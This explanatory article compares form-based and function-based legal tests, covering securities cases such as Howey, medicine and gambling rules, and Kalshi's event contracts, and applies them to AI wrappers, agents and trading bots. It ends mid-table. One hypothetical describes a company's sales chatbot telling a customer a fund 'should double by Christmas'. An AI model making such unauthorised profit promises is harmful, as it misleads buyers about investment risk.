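# Form-based and function-based legal tests for classifying AI agents and products

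## What form-based and function-based tests look at

A classification test is a legal rule for deciding whether a thing or person belongs to a regulated category, such as security, medical device, broker or therapist. A form-based test depends on a label, legal structure, licence, title or technical make-up, while a function-based test depends on what the thing or person does in practice and whom that affects. Courts and regulators have long used both, and now have to apply them to products built on artificial intelligence (AI), where a single model can explain the French Revolution in one app and manage a customer's savings in another.

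Legal duties depend on the category. A company that issues a security must generally register the offering with a regulator and disclose its finances. An investment adviser owes clients a duty of loyalty and may not put its own profit ahead of their interests. The manufacturer of a defective product can owe damages even if it took all reasonable care, while someone hurt by a bad service usually has to prove carelessness. Patricia Williams, who teaches law and humanities at Northeastern University, made a similar distinction for chatbots in Northeastern Global News' *As AI systems become more complex*, saying that civil rights and fairness laws can govern a service in ways that do not carry over to a product that broke.

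Some duties apply before a product goes on sale. In the United States, a cosmetic can be sold without approval, except for any colour additives it contains. A drug must generally either be approved through its own application or meet published conditions for its type, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guide *Is It a Cosmetic, a Drug, or Both?* That difference can decide whether a small manufacturer brings a product to market.

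### Five kinds of evidence

A court or regulator applying a classification test can draw on five kinds of evidence. From the most formal to the most functional, they are:

1. Label or title: UK law reserves the word "architect" for people on an official register, yet anyone may provide architectural services, according to the Architects Registration Board's *Who can use the title architect*.
2. Legal or technical structure: Subway's rolls are not "bread" for Irish value-added tax, because their sugar exceeds 2 percent of the weight of the flour, according to the Library of Congress' *Irish Supreme Court Rules Subway Serves Freshly Baked Cake* (2020).
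3. The maker's stated purpose: the FDA treats a fragrance as a cosmetic if the seller promises attractiveness, and as a drug if the seller promises that the scent will help the buyer sleep.
4. Actual use: the US Department of Labor (2026) proposed that, in telling employees from independent contractors, what the parties actually do should count for more than what their contract allows.
5. Effect on the user: a capsule of garlic extract is not a medicine if it does no more to the body than a helping of garlic, under the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2007).

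Real tests often mix these. The US legal test for "soap" combines structure and label. A cleanser qualifies only if it consists mainly of alkali salts of fatty acids, owes its cleaning power to them, and is described only as soap. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, not the FDA, regulates a bar that meets these conditions.

Any of the five can sort a case wrongly. A test is over-inclusive if it catches things that lack the risk the law targets, and under-inclusive if it misses things that have it. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, found both faults in existing definitions of AI. Many of them cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Definitions that require a system to achieve its goals would exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, even though that is the car a regulator should worry about most.

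Whether a rule has either fault depends on what the law is for. If the title "architect" were protected to keep buildings safe, the rule would be badly under-inclusive, since an unregistered designer only has to avoid one word. But the Architects Registration Board describes its role partly as helping people make an informed choice, and a protected title serves that aim much better. The Irish bread rule aims to separate a staple food from confectionery, as the court explained in a passage that JURIST's *Ireland Supreme Court* (2020) quotes. Subway's recipe has five times the permitted sugar, so it clearly failed the test. A critic could still fairly call the rule under-inclusive, on the grounds that a sandwich roll is closer to a staple than to cake. But the rule is easy to apply, since it requires only a recipe and a scale.

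Evidence of actual use is harder to gather and leaves more room for argument. The US Department of Labor received more than 16,000 comments on its proposal. It finalised the rule with changes, including new worked examples about farm labour contractors, digital platform workers and truck drivers.

The EU directive in the garlic case contained both a form-based and a function-based test for the same category. A German ministry had refused to let an importer sell garlic capsules as food because it considered them a medicine. Under the directive, a product is a medicine either "by presentation", if someone offers it as a treatment or preventive for disease, whether or not it works, or "by function", if it significantly affects how the body operates. Germany lost on both tests. The capsule shape was strong evidence of a medicinal presentation but could not settle the matter alone, since many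 foods come in capsules. As for function, each capsule held the equivalent of 7.4 grams of raw garlic, and Germany did not dispute that eating that much garlic would have the same effect on the arteries.

Two parts of the European Court of Justice's reasoning apply to products other than garlic. The judges explained that the presentation test protects people from products that do not do what their appearance leads buyers to expect. Regulating form makes sense in that situation because the danger comes from buyers relying on it. A sick person who trusts a useless pill may go without a proper remedy. The judges also distinguished function from risk. Garlic can cause bleeding after surgery and interfere with some drugs, but those hazards did not show that the capsules worked as a medicine. A function-based test therefore does not necessarily measure danger, though people often defend such tests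 as if they did.

### Why stated purpose falls in the middle

A stated purpose is the use a maker declares for a product. It is called "intended use" in US device law and "intended purpose" in EU law. Like a label, it is written by the maker. A seller who removes "helps you sleep" from a bottle of perfume may change the product's legal category without changing its formula.

Makers do not fully control a product's intended purpose, though, because courts and regulators may infer it from conduct. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the US provision for medical devices, intended use depends on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Advertisements, labels, the article's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all prove that intent. A firm's knowledge of a use it never advertised can also count against it.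 But if a device is already lawfully on the market for one use, the firm's knowledge that health care providers use it for another does not by itself establish that other use as intended. Intended use can also change along the supply chain, so a distributor who sells an article for a new purpose must supply labelling to match.

The FDA's guide on cosmetics gives more weight to function. Fluoride can make a toothpaste a drug because the public and the industry know what fluoride is for. The agency may also ask why consumers buy a product and what they expect it to do. A test that is nominally about the maker's purpose can therefore depend on ingredients or on customers' habits.

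The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, ties intended purpose more closely to the provider's own documents: instructions for use, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond those documents to how people actually use a system. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly answer this question. Under them, a provider cannot avoid the Act's "high-risk" category by disclaiming high-risk uses in its terms of service if its overall presentation of the system promotes those uses.

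People can also start using a product differently after it is sold, even if the maker's description of it stays the same. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, imagine a home robot, bought for cleaning, that becomes an elderly person's main companion. The box, circuitry and manual would still be those of a cleaning appliance, and only evidence about the owner's life with the robot would reveal the change. Ning and Ding conclude that regulators should reassess such products periodically, perhaps after twelve months. The drawback is that a manufacturer could not be sure at launch which duties it would owe a year later.

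### Precision is a separate question

Lawyers call a precise test a rule and a test that leaves room for judgement a standard. A form-based test need not be a rule, nor a function-based test a standard, but the Irish bread test and the garlic judgment's test both follow that pattern. The bread test looks at form and is a rule, because it uses a number to judge composition. The garlic test looks at function and is a standard, because authorities weigh a product's composition, pharmacological properties, manner of use, distribution, familiarity to consumers and risks, case by case.

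But the same judgment contains a vague standard about form. The European Court of Justice held that a product has the presentation of a medicine if its shape and packaging would give an "averagely well-informed consumer" the definite impression that it treats or prevents disease. Measuring the product can't settle whether it gives that impression. A rule about function can also be precise. To take an invented example, a legislature could provide that a food supplement becomes a medicine if a daily dose lowers blood pressure by a fixed amount in a clinical trial. That rule would be numerical and would depend only on the supplement's effect.

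The distinction is useful when someone objects that function-based tests are unpredictable. The objection is often really to vagueness, which better drafting can sometimes fix without returning to labels.

### Models, wrappers and agents

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks and has no single intended use. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. People usually use such a model through a wrapper, which consists of the interface, instructions, branding, connected tools and terms of use that a company places around it. The instructions are text that the company writes and the model receives along with the user's messages, for example telling the model to discuss only household budgeting. The company may be the model's developer or another firm that pays for access.

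A wrapper contains much of the evidence that form-based tests use, including the product's name and declared purpose, both of which a firm can quickly rewrite. Changing the wrapper can also change the product's function. For example, a model can move money only if the wrapper connects it to a payment system.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools, such as placing an order, and does not only answer. Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment from 2025 in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers, adjusted the stock and set prices. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and lost money. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, give five traits that mark out an agent:

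- it breaks a goal into smaller tasks and decides their order;
- it calls on outside software, such as a database or a web browser;
- it carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one;
- it changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email or completing a transaction;
- it checks the results and adjusts its plan.

These traits all concern what the system does, but they do not amount to a legal category. The AI Act does not define "agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, people use the word loosely for different kinds of artefact, and the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. When an agent is built on another company's model, regulators therefore have both the agent and the model to classify, as Nannini and colleagues point out, and the two companies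 may have different duties.

The word "agent" also has an older legal meaning. In the law of agency, an agent is someone with authority to act on behalf of another person, the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the technical definition does not require an AI agent to be a legal person or to have legal authority to act. Marketing software as an "agent" does not make it an agent in the legal sense.

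### One model, four offerings

Suppose that a developer trains one general-purpose model and that the public can reach it in four ways.

(a) The plain chatbot is an empty text box that will take a question on any subject.

(b) The "money coach" is an app with access to the customer's bank data, so it can see income, spending and debts.

(c) The brokerage agent has a connection to the customer's brokerage account and can place orders there.

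(d) The companion has a name and a warm manner, and it leads a depressed user through therapy exercises.

All four offerings use the same underlying model. Suppose the same person tells each of them that half their savings are gone, they can't sleep, and they don't know what to do with the rest of the money. The plain chatbot might write a few paragraphs on spreading risk and a few on insomnia. The money coach could work out how many months of rent the remaining savings would cover. The brokerage agent could immediately sell the user's remaining shares, and the companion might begin a breathing exercise. The offerings also overlap. The user could paste a bank statement into the plain chatbot, or ask it for the companion's exercises, and get much the same help from an offering with a different name.

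A test based on the model's technical make-up would put all four in one category. Nannini and colleagues see the same difficulty with agents, the vast majority of which share one basic design, so they look instead at the field an agent works in, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. A test based on names could put the four in separate categories, and the developer could change the result by renaming them. Under a test based on stated purpose, it is unclear whose statement counts when one firm built the model and another built the app. Actual use can change from one message to the next, and evidence of effect may appear only after someone is harmed. Yet duties such as registration and pre-market review apply before the first customer signs up, so someone has to decide by then whether each offering is an adviser, a broker, a medical device, a therapist, a product,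 several of these at once, or none.

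## Securities: the Howey test

In the United States, an issuer's registration and disclosure duties depend on the definition of "security" in the Securities Act of 1933. The definition is mostly a list. Some entries, such as stocks and bonds, are familiar documents, but "investment contract" is a catch-all that Congress left undefined. Lawyers usually turn to it when a product is new or odd. Courts still use the definition of "investment contract" from the Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946), a case about citrus groves.

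### The citrus groves

Two Florida companies under common control ran the groves. The W. J. Howey Company planted about 500 acres a year, kept half and sold the other half to the public to finance more planting. The other company, Howey-in-the-Hills Service, tended the trees and sold the fruit. Many buyers were guests at the Howey Company's nearby resort hotel. Guests heard about the groves while touring the countryside, and anyone who showed interest got a sales talk.

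The companies offered each prospective buyer a land contract and a service contract. An acre was a single row of 48 trees, and some buyers bought less than three-quarters of an acre. No fences separated the plots. The service contract usually ran for ten years, with no option to cancel, and gave the service company, Howey-in-the-Hills, full possession of the land. Buyers could not enter the land to market their own crop without the company's consent. The companies pooled all the fruit and paid each buyer a share of the net profits. Buyers could hire a different firm to tend their trees, but service contracts with Howey-in-the-Hills covered 85 percent of the acreage sold over three years.

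The companies had never registered any of this with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces the securities laws. The SEC sued to stop them. Two lower courts saw an ordinary land sale with a management agreement attached, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It defined an investment contract as an arrangement in which someone puts money into a common enterprise and is led to expect profits solely from the work of the promoter or another person. The facts met each element:

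- Investment of money: the buyers paid for the land because they wanted a return. They had no wish to live on it or farm it.
- Common enterprise: most plots were too small to be worth farming alone. They were useful only as parts of one large grove under one management.
- Expectation of profit: the sellers said that profits had reached 20 percent in the 1943–44 season, and that buyers could expect 10 percent a year over ten years.
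- Efforts of others: most buyers lived outside Florida and knew little about growing citrus. The service company had skilled staff, 75 tractors and full discretion over the crop. Some owners visited every year and made suggestions, but they had no legal right to a say.

The deeds were genuine and the land had value of its own, but the justices considered the transfer of land "purely incidental". They followed older state court decisions that had looked past the form of a deal to its substance, or "economic reality". The justices wanted a flexible definition because people who seek other people's money keep inventing new schemes.

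Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He noted that every buyer had inspected the land before paying, and only 42 of 51 had hired the service company. He argued that these sellers were not evading the law just because others might use the same paperwork to do so. The majority answered that the Act covers offers as well as sales, so it was enough that the companies had offered the land and the service contract together. It added that an honest mistake about the law was no excuse. Frankfurter was worried about what would now be called over-inclusion, such as applying the Act to a sale to someone who truly wanted a small orchard. But the sellers had told prospects that investing in a grove was not feasible without a service arrangement, which makes it hard to see the two contracts as separate deals.

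### When the name counts

Courts do not apply the Howey test to every instrument on the statutory list. An instrument can qualify as a security because it is called stock and has the legal features of stock, but the name alone is not enough.

In *United Housing Foundation, Inc. v. Forman* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that shares were not securities even though they were called "stock". To get an apartment in Co-op City, a huge subsidised housing project in New York, a tenant had to buy 18 shares per room at $25 each. After monthly charges rose, 57 residents sued for securities fraud, alleging that an information bulletin had misled them about who would bear higher costs. An appeals court let the case proceed, partly because the shares were called stock. The Supreme Court disagreed because the shares lacked the usual features of stock. They gave no right to dividends, and tenants could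 not pledge them or transfer them to outsiders. Each apartment had one vote regardless of how many shares came with it, and a departing tenant had to offer the shares back at the original price. The Court also found that the arrangement was not an investment contract, because the residents wanted a place to live.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Landreth Timber Co. v. Landreth* (1985), the instrument had both the name and the usual features of stock. A family had sold all the stock in its lumber business to a group led by Samuel Dennis, a tax lawyer. Fire had damaged the sawmill before the sale, rebuilding it cost more than expected, and the buyers eventually sold it at a loss. Their company then sued for $2.5 million, alleging that the family had failed to register the stock and had misrepresented the business. Relying on Howey, the family argued that the sale did not involve a security,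 because Dennis had bought a whole company to control and was not a passive investor expecting someone else to earn him a profit. The lower courts agreed.

The Supreme Court did not. It listed five usual features of common stock:

1. a right to dividends when the company distributes profits;
2. negotiability, meaning that the holder can transfer it;
3. the holder's ability to pledge it as security for a loan;
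4. votes in proportion to the number of shares;
5. the capacity to rise in value.

If an instrument is called "stock" and has all of these features, a court does not need to examine the economics of the deal. The justices explained that the Howey test exists to identify investment contracts, and that applying it to every entry on the list would make the other entries pointless. They also thought that people who buy ordinary stock expect the securities laws to protect them. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly about products that look like medicines. Finally, the justices worried that if coverage depended on who controlled a business after the sale, the parties might not know which law applied until they had litigated the question. The answer was unclear even in this case, because Dennis and his main partner never meant to run the mill themselves.

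Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, thought this gave form too much weight. The owners of a business can sell either its stock or its assets, and they usually choose for reasons, such as tax, that have nothing to do with protecting investors. Stevens believed Congress wanted to help people who cannot get inside information or bargain for guarantees, whereas someone buying a whole company can usually do both. His complaint is fair, because the majority's rule makes some sophisticated buyers eligible for protection they may not need, but the rule also lets everyone know which rules apply before they sign.

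Promissory notes, which are written promises to repay money, fall somewhere between stock and investment contracts. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a farmers' cooperative had raised money by selling uninsured notes that holders could cash in on demand. It marketed them as an "Investment Program" and paid more interest than local banks. After the cooperative went bankrupt, holders sued its auditor. The Court ruled that the notes were securities under the family-resemblance test. Under this test, a court presumes from the name that a note is a security, but the note's function can rebut that presumption. The presumption fails if the note closely resembles a kind used in ordinary commerce or consumer lending, such as a home mortgage. To judge the resemblance, the court considers why the parties made the deal, how widely the seller offered the notes, what the public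 would reasonably expect, and whether something else, such as another regulatory scheme, already reduces the risk.

### A stock exchange presented as a game

In the late 1990s, the operators of a website called StockGeneration tried to use a label to stay outside securities law. Their case reached the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, as *Securities and Exchange Commission v. SG Ltd* (2001). The district court had dismissed the SEC's complaint without a trial, so the appeals judges had to assume the SEC's account of the facts was true.

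According to that account, SG Ltd., a company registered in Dominica, sold shares in eleven imaginary companies on a "virtual stock exchange". SG set all the prices itself. It urged visitors to buy shares in one "privileged company" and promised that their price would rise by an average of 10 percent a month, or about 215 percent a year. It called this a "game without any risk". At least 800 people in the United States paid real money. In late 1999 they began having trouble getting it back, and the following spring SG cut the price of every share to one ten-thousandth of its value.

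SG argued that StockGeneration was entertainment. The district court had accepted this, reasoning that securities belong to the commercial world and that a "clearly marked and defined game" does not. The First Circuit rejected the distinction, holding that judges must apply the Howey test regardless of names and that games are not exempt.

SG also used the label to argue that its players were paying for fun, which would make them consumers, like the tenants of Co-op City, rather than investors. The appeals judges compared what the two groups had been told. The Co-op City bulletin had stressed that the project was non-profit and never offered the prospect of a return. SG had talked about games, but it had also guaranteed large profits.

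The other elements gave SG little help. Courts disagree about what makes an enterprise "common". The First Circuit required "horizontal commonality", which means that investors' money is pooled and they share the profits and risks. SG said on its website that players' money accumulated in a single account. The SEC alleged that SG could pay existing players only while new ones kept joining, so all players shared the risk that new ones would stop. As for the efforts of others, SG ran the exchange and told customers that playing with the privileged shares took practically no time.

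The label still had some value as evidence. SG's disclaimers supported a plausible argument that nobody in their right mind would have expected guaranteed profits. The appeals judges left that question for trial, but it was apparently never tried. The defendants settled, and the SEC obtained permanent injunctions in May 2003, according to the SEC's *SG Ltd. (Stock Generation Ltd.) et al*. The decision establishes that calling something a game does not settle whether it is a security, but leaves open how much a clear and honest disclaimer might count.

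### The 2026 interpretation on crypto assets

Crypto assets, which are units of value recorded on a shared digital ledger, have been the hardest recent cases for the Howey test. From 2017 the SEC applied the test to them mostly through lawsuits and other enforcement actions, and critics complained that the industry had to learn the rules by being sued. On March 17, 2026, the SEC issued a formal interpretation, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator of futures markets, said it would follow. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) sorts these assets into five categories by their "characteristics, uses, and functions".

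| Category | What it is | Example | Is it a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | A token that people need in order to use or run a working crypto network | Bitcoin, Ether | No |
| Digital collectible | A token for art, game items or internet jokes | CryptoPunks | No |
| Digital tool | A token with a practical use, such as a ticket or membership | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
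| Stablecoin | A token meant to hold a steady value against something like the dollar | Dollar-backed payment tokens | Depends on its features and issuer |
| Digital security | A stock, bond or other listed instrument in token form | A tokenised share | Yes |

Some assets fit more than one category, and others may fit none. A token can also change categories. A meme coin, which has little use beyond being fun to trade, could become a digital commodity if it later gains a role in a working network.

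The categories mostly concern function, but Congress has added a form-based test for some stablecoins. Under the GENIUS Act of 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, a payment stablecoin is not a security if its issuer has the required government approval. An otherwise similar coin from an unapproved issuer might be a security, depending on the facts.

A "no" in the table applies only to the token itself. Someone can still sell the token as part of an investment contract, as the Howey companies did with land. According to the SEC and CFTC, this happens when an issuer attracts money by promising "essential managerial efforts" that would lead a reasonable buyer to expect profits. The issuer or someone it has authorised must make the promise, and it must reach the buyer by the time of the sale. A plan with milestones, staff, funding and an explanation of how holders will profit probably creates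 an investment contract, while a vague promise probably does not.

Suppose a start-up sells tokens for a file-storage network it has not yet built, publishes a timetable, and says the tokens will gain value as its engineers add features. The sale is an investment contract, so the start-up must register it or find an exemption. Buyers who resell their tokens may also be selling securities for as long as the next buyer would reasonably connect the tokens with the start-up's promises.

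The tokens can leave the investment contract in two main ways. The start-up may finish the work it promised and announce this, or it may fail in a way that means nobody could still reasonably expect the work to happen, for example by publicly abandoning the project. After either event, the securities laws no longer apply to trades in the tokens unless the start-up makes new promises that create a new contract. The start-up remains liable for earlier fraud or for failing to register the original sale.

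This gives issuers considerable influence over their legal status. If an issuer promises to make its network "decentralised", the SEC and CFTC will judge whether it has succeeded by the issuer's definition of the word, even if the market understands it differently. An issuer could choose an easy definition and stop being subject to the securities laws sooner. It could also avoid those laws from the start by staying vague. That seems perverse, since buyers of a vaguely described project have less information and arguably need disclosure more. And if buyers rely on the claims of an enthusiastic promoter with no ties to the issuer, those claims do not count.

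One argument for the interpretation is that sellers' statements have always mattered under Howey. The grove companies' profit forecasts helped show that buyers expected profit, and the non-profit language in the Co-op City bulletin helped show that buyers there did not. It would also be odd to hold a company to a promise it never made, and an issuer that describes its plans misleadingly can still face a fraud claim if the sale involved a security. But the interpretation goes beyond using statements as evidence of what buyers expected. It goes some way towards letting the seller define when its obligations end, which makes the test work more like one based on a maker's stated purpose.

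Law firms have read the document similarly. Pillsbury advised clients that labels and technology will matter less than structure and communication. Davis Polk thought the biggest remaining uncertainty was when, and for how long, a token stays subject to an investment contract. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) points out that the interpretation also leaves state securities law unresolved and does not necessarily bind courts. The interpretation replaced 2019 SEC staff guidance, and Cahill's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* connects it with a changed attitude under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. The Supreme Court's test did not change. A flexible standard lets an agency change its approach without a change in the statute, which may be a drawback for companies that have to plan years ahead.

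### AI trading agents and the efforts of others

Under Howey, courts classify the transaction rather than the object sold. The SEC and CFTC note that, besides citrus groves, courts have found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and receipts for warehoused Scotch whisky. This makes the test easier to apply to general-purpose models, because a court can look at what a company offered to the people who paid without deciding whether the model itself is a security.

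Suppose a company builds an AI agent that trades shares. It could sell the agent as a program that customers run on their own computers, using their own strategies. It could connect the agent to each customer's brokerage account, as in the brokerage offering described earlier. Or it could collect customers' money in a single fund, let the agent trade with it, and divide the gains.

The downloaded program looks like a tool. The securities laws generally do not cover things that people buy to use, and a customer who devises the strategy is relying largely on their own efforts. The pooled fund looks much more like the groves, because it pools customers' money as the groves pooled fruit. The brokerage agent is harder to classify. Each customer's money stays in a separate account, so there is no pool of the kind the First Circuit looked for. Some other appeals courts have accepted a looser link,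 in which the investor's fortunes depend on the promoter's skill or success, and a company that takes a cut of each customer's profits might meet that standard. Even without an investment contract, the company may owe duties as a broker or adviser.

The pooled fund also raises the question of whether profits made by software come from "the efforts of others". The company could argue that it manages nothing, because the agent picks every trade. None of the decisions above concerned an AI agent, but they suggest that this argument would usually fail. The grove owners depended on tractors as well as people, and nobody thought the tractors' work fell outside "the efforts of others". Likewise, a company that trains an agent, gives it money and keeps it running is making an effort through a machine.

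Appeals courts have since stopped reading the word "solely" literally, and now ask whether the efforts of people other than the investor are "the undeniably significant ones". Courts have also come to exclude administrative, technical or clerical work, even if the investment could not operate without it. The company might argue that running servers is technical work of this kind, but deciding what to buy and when to sell is a large part of a fund manager's job, and it is hard to call that clerical just because software does it.

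Crypto miners earn newly created tokens by contributing computing power to a network, and they often combine their computers in a pool. The pool's operator coordinates the work and pays out the rewards. The SEC and CFTC consider this role administrative when the miners supply the computing power themselves, but they count the operator's activities as essential managerial efforts when the miners passively rely on the operator to supply it. Customers of the pooled trading fund would be passive in the same way, since the company supplies both the model and the computers.

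The agencies also discussed staking, in which owners lock up tokens to help a network check transactions and receive rewards for doing so. A custodian can stake tokens for customers without creating a security only if it does not use them for trading, speculation or other discretionary activities. In one version of the service, the provider decides only which operator will run the necessary computer, and the agencies accept that software may make that choice. Automation seems to matter much less here than the amount of discretion involved, and a trading agent has a great deal of discretion.

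The argument that nobody manages the agent would be stronger if it were literally true. The SEC and CFTC do not regard Bitcoin as a security, partly because its value depends on a network that runs by programmed rules and that no central party controls. A trading agent could run on a similar network, hold its own funds and follow code that its developer can no longer change. People who bought in years later might not be relying on anyone's continuing work, but they would be hoping for good investment decisions rather than demand for a token, so the comparison with Bitcoin is imperfect. Early sales could still be investment contracts if the developer had promised at the outset that the agent would make money. A court would have to decide whether work completed before the sale is enough to meet the Howey test, or whether the agent's own decisions can count as the efforts of a "third party"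 even though it is not a legal person.

User control could also cause disputes. A company might add a button that lets customers veto trades, then argue that they manage their own investments. The Howey buyers also had some formal influence, since they could have chosen another service company. If almost no customers use the veto or know enough to use it well, a court looking at economic reality would probably give it little weight.

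AI may also complicate the evidence about promises. Under the 2026 interpretation, direct private communications between an issuer and a buyer can create an expectation of profit. A company could keep profit forecasts off its website while its sales chatbot tells a customer that the fund should double by Christmas. Even if the company never authorised that forecast, it chose to let the chatbot speak to customers on its behalf, and the customer would have read the forecast before paying.

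## Gambling: prizes, chance and event contracts

The operators of StockGeneration called an investment a game to stay out of securities law. Gambling businesses more often describe a game as entertainment, a promotion or a financial market. A company whose description is accepted can avoid gambling licences, gambling taxes and duties towards people who cannot stop playing.

Most US states use some version of a three-part test. An activity is gambling if the player gives up something of value ("consideration"), the result depends on chance, and a winner receives something of value (a "prize"). The test is mainly about function, but a designer can often remove one element on paper and leave the experience almost unchanged:

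- Consideration: a sweepstakes offers free entry by post, so nobody has to pay. "Sweepstakes casinos" stretch the idea by selling coins that players can't cash out and adding "free" coins that they can.
- Chance: an arcade operator adds a step that rewards memory or quick reactions, then calls the machine a game of skill. Some states ask whether chance outweighs skill and others only whether chance plays a material part, so the same machine can be legal in one state and illegal in the next.
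- Prize: a "social casino" sells chips for slot machines and poker but never buys them back.

### Chips and loot boxes

In *Kater v. Churchill Downs* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered whether a social casino's chips were a "thing of value". Big Fish Casino gave new players free chips and sold them more when they ran out. Cheryl Kater bought chips, lost more than $1,000 worth, and sued under a Washington State law that lets people recover gambling losses. The company pointed to its terms of use, under which the chips had no monetary value and nobody could exchange them for cash.

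The judges ruled for Kater because Washington's definition of a thing of value includes a credit that extends the privilege of playing a game without charge, and a Big Fish player needed chips to keep playing. The terms of use did not change that. But the result depended heavily on the wording of Washington's statute. A year earlier, in *Mason v. Machine Zone*, the Fourth Circuit had rejected a similar claim over a virtual casino because Maryland's statute covers only lost "money".

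European authorities have disagreed over loot boxes, which are video game packs of random virtual items that the player sees only after opening the pack. In April 2018 Belgium's gaming regulator concluded that paid loot boxes in Overwatch, FIFA 18 and Counter-Strike: Global Offensive were illegal games of chance. Belgian law requires a stake, an element of chance, and a win or loss of any kind. A rare digital footballer could therefore count as a win even if the player could never sell it.

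The Dutch regulator also imposed penalties of up to €10 million on Electronic Arts over the player packs in its FIFA games. In March 2022 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for such cases, overturned them. It held that opening packs was not a game in its own right, because most players earned packs through play and used the footballers in matches, and the wider game depended on skill.

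The Belgian and Dutch authorities examined much the same product, and both considered what players did with it, but they disagreed about how much of it to assess. A pack is almost pure chance when assessed alone, but it is also a small part of a football game. Regulators have to decide whether to assess the part or the whole before they can apply a function-based test.

### Sports bets on a derivatives exchange

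An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 60 percent. Kalshi, a US company, runs an exchange for event contracts on subjects such as elections, films and the weather. The CFTC licensed it in 2020 as a "designated contract market", the legal term for a derivatives exchange.

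Kalshi began listing sports contracts in January 2025. It did not need the CFTC's approval, because a licensed exchange can certify for itself that a new contract is lawful and list it the next business day. Customers can trade on who wins a game, by how many points, or what song opens the Super Bowl halftime show. Sports accounted for more than 90 percent of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95 percent of its revenue, according to the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026).

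Unlike a social casino, Kalshi has not removed an element of the three-part test. Its customers risk money on an uncertain result and collect cash if they are right. Kalshi argues instead that its contracts belong to a federal category, and that federal law overrides, or "pre-empts", state gambling law. The Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026) accepted the argument, which runs as follows:

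1. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps that people trade on a licensed exchange.
2. The Act's definition of a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".
3. The result of a game has such consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and towns, so a contract on the result is a swap.
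4. Kalshi's exchange has the licence. States therefore cannot ban the trading there, although they can still regulate gambling elsewhere.

The Third Circuit added that Congress created the CFTC in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state rules, and that state bans would bring that patchwork back. It also relied on a "special rule" from 2010 that lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts involving "gaming" if they are contrary to the public interest. On this reading, Congress knew that some event contracts would involve gaming and let the CFTC decide whether to prohibit them.

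Nevada, whose gaming regulator had ordered Kalshi to stop, persuaded the Ninth Circuit of a different argument:

1. A customer can bet at Caesars Sportsbook that the Las Vegas Raiders will win by more than 7.5 points, or buy a Kalshi contract that pays out on the same condition. Both are wagers in the ordinary sense.
2. In ordinary English the game is the "event", and the winner is only its outcome. The economic consequence must also be inherent in the event, since almost anything has some effect on somebody's income.
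3. If sports bets were swaps, bets at Caesars would be swaps too. The Act forbids ordinary customers to enter into swaps away from a licensed exchange, so everyone who bets at a casino would be breaking federal law.
4. Congress has legislated on gambling many times and left most of it to the states. It would not have overturned that arrangement with a few general words in a law about Wall Street.

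The third step is the most damaging to Kalshi. The Third Circuit called such consequences far-fetched and noted that federal regulators could avoid them through definitions. The Ninth Circuit replied that regulators would need to exclude friendly ping-pong bets only if the statute covered them. It also pointed out that Kalshi already lists table tennis.

The distinction between events and outcomes is less convincing. It might also exclude contracts on who wins an election. Those seem closer to what Congress meant to cover, because an election can change taxes and trade policy. The Ninth Circuit sent the question of Kalshi's election contracts back to the trial court.

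Kalshi's case against the states rests on function as well as form. The definition of a swap is largely functional because it depends on what triggers payment, and Kalshi's reading follows its wording closely. Judge Roth, who dissented in the Third Circuit, conceded that the contracts fit "comfortably" within the definition on a plain reading, but she accused the majority of letting registration and branding turn gambling into futures trading, as if by alchemy.

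The form-based part of Kalshi's case rests on its licence and its power to certify its own contracts. The Ninth Circuit tested that part with a hypothetical in which Kalshi certified a life-insurance policy as a swap and the CFTC did nothing. The judges did not think all 50 states would then lose the power to regulate the policy, and noted that Kalshi did not suggest otherwise.

Kalshi argued that it functions differently from a sportsbook because its exchange does not take the other side of a trade, set the odds or profit when customers lose. The Ninth Circuit dismissed these points because they are not part of the definition of a swap, and observed that a Kalshi affiliate trades on the exchange. As a matter of policy, the differences may deserve more weight, since a business that does not gain from customers' losses has less reason to steer them into bad bets. But it still earns fees when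 they trade too much, and losing the rent money harms a customer equally in either case.

Kalshi's own statements also weakened its case. It had advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". In 2024, while defending its election contracts in another court, it had argued that a contract on a sporting event was the classic example of gaming.

### Where the dispute stands

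In *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), which covered cases from Ohio and Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit also ruled against Kalshi. It added a ground, holding that federal law would not displace the two states' gambling laws even if the contracts were swaps.

| Court | Date | Are sports contracts swaps? | Can the state enforce its gambling law for now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit (New Jersey) | April 6, 2026 | Yes | No |
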